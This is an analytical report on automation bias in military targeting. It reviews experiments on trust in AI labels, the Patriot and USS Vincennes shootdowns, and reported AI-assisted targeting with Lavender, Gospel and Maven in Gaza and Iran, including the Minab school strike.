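In one setting, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. The clips had correct labels, wrong labels or no labels, and the labels were styled after those of a commercial program called Athena AI. After the labels had shown no effect in the first 54 people, the researchers darkened and blurred the videos and tested 27 more people.

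The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. What the stranger was carrying mattered much more. These are the estimated chances of a correct decision when the label was wrong, for a stranger in military clothing in the first setting and a woman in the second:

| Object carried | Correct decision | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rifle | Shoot | 94% | 87% |
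| Camera | Hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | Shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 86% | 74% |

Participants were too quick to fire. They shot roughly four in ten of the unarmed strangers in the clear videos and about half in the blurred ones, and they usually shot the person with the camera, which had an unusual shape. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants hesitated to pull the trigger, because 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct in one category and 68.9 per cent in the other. But those figures fit the rest of the data only if 96.1 per cent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct and 68.9 per cent is the share of decisions to shoot that were correct. On that reading, about three in ten shots in the clear videos hit someone without a weapon.

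To explain why the labels had no effect, the researchers suggest that labels may add little when a situation is simple and people trust their own eyes. But in the camera clips, people trusted their eyes and were usually wrong, so a correct label could have prevented many mistakes. Participants remained confident even in their wrong decisions, and they were more confident in the blurred round, although they made more errors in it.

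Participants' own accounts of how the labels affected them were no more reliable. In the blurred round, they said that wrong labels had made their decisions worse in 45 per cent of cases and that correct labels had helped in 38 per cent, but no such effect was detectable in what they did. An army that relies on questionnaires to check whether soldiers use a system properly could be badly misled.

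Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, give several possible reasons why the labels had so little influence. The researchers had told participants that labels could be wrong, and people tend to prefer familiar methods, such as looking for themselves. Many participants also said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. That was sensible here, since half of the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, but abandoning a system after one error would be a mistake if it were right 99 per cent of the time.

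The sample of 27 participants was also too small to rule out an important effect. In the blurred rifle clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, a large difference that was not statistically significant. The result still shows that labels do not always sway people.

### Why the results differ

One reason is the order in which people see the evidence and the advice. In the aircraft test, participants committed to an answer before receiving advice, which probably made them less willing to change it. In a targeting office, the officer often sees the software's recommendation before looking at the evidence. The aircraft experiments may therefore underestimate how much software influences people who have not yet formed a view.

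An Australian cadet could check the machine's advice by watching the stranger's hands, while the Israeli personnel had to rely on the information they received about a target. A label beside a visible object is easier to ignore than a claim that a man's phone calls link him to an armed group.

Reliability probably matters even more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft and video experiments, about half of the machine advice was wrong. A soldier who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has a much stronger reason to stop checking than a cadet who has seen two correct labels and two wrong ones. Low rates of automation bias with an unreliable machine are therefore weak evidence that people would show little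 bias with a reliable one.

Higher stakes could make people more or less willing to follow a machine's advice. The Israeli results suggest people trust software less when many civilians might die. But Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because it lets them feel less responsible for a terrible outcome. That motive may be weak in an experiment, where nobody dies and participants know researchers are recording their choices.

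None of the experiments reproduced a long shift. West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and the Australian session lasted about 20 minutes. Some Australian participants found the clips slow and felt no urgency. An operator who reviews targets for hours, perhaps spending 20 seconds on each, as some sources reported for the Israeli system Lavender, may behave differently from a participant who makes ten or twelve decisions. The experiments also tested people one at a time. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a unit's procedures require its members to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the unit can make serious errors even if none of them is prone to automation bias.

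### What the results imply for training

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". This is plausible, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making. But nobody randomly assigned the cadets to receive that training, and the academy selects its students, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of West Point's teaching from traits the cadets already had.

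The results give limited support to the idea that lessons about AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets had a stronger AI background, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the combined sample, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for it. General military training, motivation, skill with the aircraft, or some kind of AI experience that the questions did not capture might explain the gap better.

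Cadets were enthusiastic about AI but cautious about its abilities. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, whereas civilians agreed by a margin of 26.6 points. Earlier surveys of US cadets and military personnel by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, found a similar mix of enthusiasm and caution. Kahn and colleagues say the respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". These attitudes are encouraging, but the Australian questionnaires show how much people's accounts of a machine's influence can differ from their behaviour.

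Outside the military, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reports that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to process can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This suggests that exercises in which soldiers have to find planted errors would be better training than lectures on how neural networks work.

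An army could test such training cheaply. It could randomly choose half of a class to take the exercises, then give everyone the same recommendations some months later. The test system should be as accurate as the one the soldiers will use, and the test should include targets the software fails to flag, because the aircraft experiments gave participants no chance to make errors of omission. The training would have succeeded if trained soldiers rejected more wrong recommendations than untrained ones did, without also rejecting more correct ones.

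### Whether operators notice unequal error

None of these experiments tested whether operators notice that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. The aircraft test involved no groups of people. The Israeli experiments varied the source of the advice, the expected harm and the amount of information. The Australian experiment came closest, because it varied the stranger's sex and clothing, but the labels were wrong equally often for everyone.

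It did find a small skew in the participants' own decisions. When a clear video showed a stranger with a gun and the label was wrong, participants had an estimated 92 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the stranger was a woman and 97 per cent if the stranger was a man. The paper's discussion states the reverse, but its estimates consistently show better decisions about men. Most participants were men, and the researchers suggest that a more balanced sample might have produced a different result. In clear videos, decisions were also slightly less accurate for strangers in civilian clothes than for those in military clothes. An operator's own errors could therefore add to a system's bias or partly offset it.

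Ten or twelve cases are far too few for anyone to notice unequal error from experience. Take the earlier example of software whose recommendations are wrong 7 per cent of the time in community A and 17 per cent in community B. Using a standard statistical test, an analyst who wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would need about this many cases from each community:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.07 × 0.93 + 0.17 × 0.83] / 0.10² ≈ 162

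The reviewer in that example saw about seven cases from community B in a shift, so collecting 162 would take more than 22 shifts. The reviewer would also have to learn the truth about every case and keep count. People who rely on memory would probably need more cases, and a few vivid mistakes could convince them of a skew that does not exist.

A realistic experiment would therefore have to run for weeks or compress hundreds of cases into a few sessions. Some participants could see the system's error rates for each community, and others only its overall accuracy. If the first group checked recommendations about community B more carefully and caught more of the errors there, armies would have good reason to show operators those rates. If both groups behaved alike, it would be better to correct the software or require a second review for community B, because warning operators would not protect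 the people the bias affects.

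## Investigations of the Patriot and USS Vincennes accidents

The crews of two American air-defence systems, the army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis, shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, and investigators later reconstructed what the equipment showed and what the crews did. Both systems followed rules that engineers had written, instead of learning from examples. Writers on automation often cite the Patriot as an example of relying too much on a machine and Aegis as an example of relying too little. The records support the claim about the Patriot much better than the claim about Aegis.

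### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries defended troops against ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado returning to Kuwait had just begun its descent when a battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

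This sequence comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, starting with the classification rules. The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

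The Tornado's encrypted identification reply, called Mode 4, probably failed because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. A power fault might also have disabled Mode 1, but the inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace to compare with the symbol on their screen. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and covered generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

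US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and it disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will sometimes fail, and a system that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility needs another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

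### The F/A-18 and an order to get ready

Little more than a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, explains how this happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby, apparently so that they could take a second look before firing.

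Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, its seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

Tighter classification criteria might have saved the Tornado but would not necessarily have removed a false track. Misplaced trust was also only part of the problem here. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, so he could not predict what his order would do. Commanders had added the standby arrangement as a safeguard, but it meant that a routine instruction was in effect the decision to fire.

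An army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

### Two mistakes among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent Pentagon advisory committee, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and certainly or probably stopped every one.

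Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties. Patriot units also engaged nine missiles, which means that two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, killed friendly aircrew. The two rates differ so much because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft, a base-rate problem that also affected the NSA's search of phone records. There were more chances for error than sorties, because some 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft, giving millions of possible observations.

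The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share their data reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

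People also made identification errors when they weren't using the Patriot. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

### How crews learned to trust the Patriot

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots operate at lower altitudes, where aircraft of all kinds make identification harder. Hawley took part in early studies suggesting that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and in its first guidance the army told units not to use it.

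That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when the army used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to control each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the army complacent. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about this kind of reliance on automation, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything".

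Hawley is describing his own foresight, so it is reasonable to treat his account with some caution. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. An army inquiry criticised training for its emphasis on "rote drills". Crews who practise a fixed response to correct alarms get little practice in recognising a false one. In Hawley's view, a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon effectively fully automatic, even with a person at the controls.

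Operators find it hard to stay vigilant even with good training. The general in charge of the army's air-defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement without stopping it altogether.

In response, the army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, where trainees learned how to question a classification. But as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

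In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces the problem to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors typically set the requirements, build the system and let operators test it near the end, when major changes are expensive. The army's own researchers began by studying Patriot operators' alertness and ended by warning against blaming them for design decisions made years earlier. Better training can still help, but a crew may be training to compensate for a fault that the system's designers could have removed.

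### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking, displays and missile control. It recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare what the consoles had shown with what the crew remembered. The approximate times below come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

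| Minutes after detection | Events |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off. |
| 2–3 | The ship begins warning the aircraft on military and then civilian distress frequencies. |
| 3 | An operator sees a military identification code and announces an Iranian F-14 fighter. One of the ship's guns jams. |
| 4 | At 28 miles, the ship tells its command that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. |
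| 5 | The aircraft passes 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet. The captain holds fire. |
| 6 | At about 15 miles, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending. |
| 7 | The captain orders the launch. Two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship. |

The captain of the Vincennes learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. Once the aircraft approached ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide. At the same time he was fighting Iranian gunboats, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment around the control room.

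The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airport from which Flight 655 took off, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the American 4 July holiday. The flight was also 27 minutes late. A sailor looked for it in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark and the airports were in different time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

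### Whether the crew overruled a correct machine

Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output. The investigation supports only part of this account.

| | What the equipment recorded | What made it easy to misread | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb | The large screens could not display current altitude, and the consoles had no indicator for climb or descent | A rapid descent |
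| Identification code | Mode III code 6760 throughout, plus a brief military Mode II code | The operator had to move the range setting by hand to follow the aircraft | A code used by Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | No identification, because Aegis could not determine type | The crew entered the track into the system as an F-14 | An F-14 |

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Aegis therefore gave the crew no civilian identification that they could have rejected. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III.

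The military code was a real reading that probably came from another aircraft. An operator had set the equipment to query the area around the airport, and it kept querying that area as Flight 655 flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew trusted this machine reading too much.

The system had the aircraft's altitude right, but the crew got it wrong. The officer who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats should have checked the report against his own console, but he passed it on without looking. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he considered reliable. Nobody appears to have read the correct altitude and disbelieved it, so algorithm aversion is a poor description of this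 mistake as well.

The reason the first officer saw a descent is still disputed. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that doesn't fit what they expect. Ding recounts a later theory that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for data under the old number would then have seen that aircraft descending. The crew may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude.

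Each of these errors would have been harder to make with a better display. An engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers had sensible objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators. Without the indicator, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments themselves during combat. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended exploring a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

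The captain might still have shot down the airliner if he had been told its correct altitude. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and this one had not answered repeated warnings. The false report reached the captain only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, and investigators cannot tell from the tapes how much weight he gave it.

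### A rule that presumed hostility

The less redacted version of the report shows another influence on the crew. Under standing guidance, American ships in the area were to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Flight 655 carried a similar label before anyone called it an F-14.

People wrote this skew into the procedure. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists ten civilian flights due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and the rule would have marked all of them as presumed enemies. The label reflected only where an aircraft had come from, so a crew that treated both the label and the departure airport as grounds for suspicion would have counted the same fact twice.

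Experience could have made the presumption seem reasonable. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. Their crews therefore had little practice with airliners that did not reply.

### Too much reliance and too little

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of over-reliance, although the Patriot crew had almost no way to check the machine. Their trust came more from army policy than from a personal failing. The Vincennes crew relied too much on one reading, neglected another and accepted a colleague's mistake. Telling them to trust the machine more would have helped with the altitude but could have made them more certain that the aircraft was an F-14.

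After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get permission. Hawley writes that the change effectively took the Patriot out of the war, but luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping. He also warns that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on checking everything.

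In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding recounts that the Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for long periods. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

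Patriot crews needed to know that the system handled ballistic missiles well, could mistake a returning aircraft with a dead transponder for a missile, and became less accurate after running continuously for days. A general instruction to trust or distrust it would therefore be of little use.

### What the accidents reveal about systems that learn

People wrote the Patriot's rules, so investigators could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. A system that learns from data may have no written rules to inspect, so engineers would have to test it to find out which flight paths lead it to classify aircraft as missiles. Basing the Patriot's criteria on missiles worldwide was like training a system on data from the wrong place, but that similarity does not show how often a learned system would make the same mistake.

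The findings about people apply more directly. An operator who has a minute and no second source will find a false alarm just as hard to check whether the software followed written rules or learned its own. With either kind of software, an operator can also forget which mode a weapon is in. But these crews believed they were about to be attacked, whereas an officer reviewing a house as a possible target can often wait. Planned strikes may therefore involve less time pressure than these accidents did. The accidents also provide little evidence about the effects of approving hundreds of similar recommendations.

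Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991 but gives no count of them, so an error rate for operators cannot be calculated from the accidents either. The inquiries also did not test whether either system made more errors about some groups of people than others.

Inquiries also tend to focus on the people who were present. Ding notes that the 153-page Vincennes report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never to RCA. Military officers usually staff boards of inquiry and may be reluctant to implicate senior procurement officials. Yet government auditors had examined Aegis testing before the shootdown and found that crews could often deduce the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks.

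Armies that use learning systems could copy Aegis's detailed recording. A useful record would include the software version, the data it received, and what the operator saw and did. Without the Vincennes tapes, investigators would have had much less evidence to challenge the testimony of four crew members who believed the airliner was descending.

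## Reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Outsiders know about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza since 2023 and in Iran since February 2026 mainly from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The governments involved dispute some of these accounts and decline to discuss others. There is no public record of this targeting comparable to the published Vincennes inquiry, which drew on the ship's own tapes.

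### How Lavender and Gospel reportedly work

Israel's Lavender system scores people, while its Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The fullest account of Lavender is *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI that generated targets.

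According to these officers, the military trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for similar features and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phones, and often changing addresses, which families fleeing bombardment also do.

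One officer said the people who assembled the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers. A model trained on such labels would tend to give other rescue workers high scores.

The Israeli military has described Gospel as a tool that automatically extracts intelligence and recommends targets to an analyst. The military's stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. This is a weak measure of accuracy, because analysts who accept recommendations without checking them also produce a match. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that the military had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021.

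### The model, its threshold and the commanders' rules

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks in, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then approved general use of the list, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. Sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was male.

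If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no affiliation with Hamas. Sampling error is a minor problem, because even a sample of 300 has a margin of error of only 3.4 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the checkers presumably compared Lavender with the military's other intelligence, so they would have counted a mistake common to both as correct. Affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

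Checking a target's sex catches very few mistakes, because it misses every man wrongly marked as a target. Suppose that 1,000 recommendations include 100 errors, five of them involving women. The check removes those five and leaves 95 errors among 995 approvals, so the share of wrong approvals falls from 10 to about 9.5 per cent.

The sources also said the military permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. It often attacked people in their family homes, using a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" that signalled when they had arrived.

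These claims concern different parts of the process:

| Reported claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The training data included civil-defence workers | The model |
| About 10 per cent of those marked were errors | The model, at the threshold in use during the check |
| As many as 37,000 people were on the list | The threshold and the definition of an operative |
| Officers took 20 seconds and checked for a man | The commanders' rules |
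| 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for a junior militant | The commanders' rules |
| Strikes hit people at home | The commanders' rules |

One source told Abraham that the size of the list kept changing as officers moved the score threshold for inclusion. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, among whom errors are probably more common, so the 90 per cent figure may not hold for every version of the list.

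The commanders' rules could account for far more civilian deaths than the model's mistakes. With a 10 per cent error rate, ten of every 100 strikes would be aimed at the wrong person. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would allow up to 1,500 deaths in the same 100 strikes, even if the model made no mistakes. The 1,500 figure is the maximum allowed, not a count of actual deaths.

### The Israeli denial and later reporting

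The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. According to the military, analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful, and commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

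Part of this dispute is about wording, since the same software can cross-reference sources and rank people. The dispute about checking is factual, but both sides could be partly right if the written rules required an independent examination and officers under pressure skipped it. A random sample of target files, showing how long each officer spent on them, could settle the question, but the military has not released one.

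Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024), in The Washington Post, supports some of Abraham's account. Dwoskin reported that the military turned to Gospel to find new targets after bombing had used up its existing list, and that senior officers had argued about the quality of intelligence from AI. One soldier said that staff normally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. After the war began, one was sometimes enough, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any. An internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language software misunderstood slang. The military replied that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

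Both articles describe checks that weakened under pressure, though the soldier in Dwoskin's article describes more checking than Abraham's sources do. In an experiment, Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts. This does not necessarily contradict the articles, because nobody had ordered the participants to adopt a list.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The American company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which covers more of the targeting process than Lavender reportedly does. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask it for a list of targets of one type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Maven then suggests which unit should attack and with what munition. After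 a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list, all within minutes.

In late 2024 the developers added Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

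Journalists' sources disagree about how much of the target list came from Maven. People familiar with the planning told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list, may have been mistaken*) that Maven had suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that people compile the lists of fixed sites over decades. The two accounts are compatible if Maven drew its suggestions partly from those older lists.

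### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that it had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The school had had an online presence for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

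Staff had begun sending the children home because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who was in the yard when the first missile hit the school steps. She said the second came less than a minute later.

Estimates of the number of dead have varied:

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children |
|---|---:|---:|
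| Iranian officials, by March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified all 157 by name from public sources and found that every child was 13 or younger. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) gives an upper estimate of 168 deaths, with 95 to 111 people injured. The UN's figures match Airwars' exactly, so they may not be a separate count. Some news reports say that 168 children died, probably mistaking the total for the number of children.

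### How the school stayed on the target list

Within days, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested that outdated targeting information might explain the strike. A preliminary military inquiry reached a similar view. People briefed on it told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had passed on data that labelled the school a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had used the data to create the strike coordinates.

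It remains unclear what the military thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that officials had identified it as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

At least one American analyst had noticed the change and, in 2019, recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, so the information never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times, and others credit it to Bloomberg. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors criticised the system in 2020.

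In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three anonymous sources said the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts prompting users to verify the information again. Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and said it had contributed directly to the strike on the school.

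Target vetting, a safeguard that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, may also have failed. It is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that nobody outside the military knows whether the vetting took place.

Organisations made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In 1999, the CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the resulting air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

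### Whether Maven was at fault

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI was to blame, thought it unlikely, and suspected ordinary human error. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it could have compared the images or searched the internet.

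Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They agreed that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. But they said that Maven had then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

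Some of those staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises this part of Bloomberg's report and its account of staff cuts. The Pentagon had cut the staff of its civilian-protection units by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school before the strike.

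The headline of that article overstates its contents, which describe old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as joint causes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The database entry was wrong years before the war, so Maven did not create the target. It may still have passed the error on by putting the school on a list of recommendations, which could make the entry look as if it had been checked. Albergotti is probably right that software could have spotted the playground, but apparently nobody had set up Maven to look for one.

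The sources may also be biased, since officers who approved targets have a reason to blame the software or the DIA, and Palantir has a reason to blame the data. Several news organisations may have spoken to the same few officials, so agreement between their reports is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### What the official inquiries have released

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the explosion. By 11 March, two officials had told The Intercept that the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said only that the explosion "correlated" with an American strike (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026).

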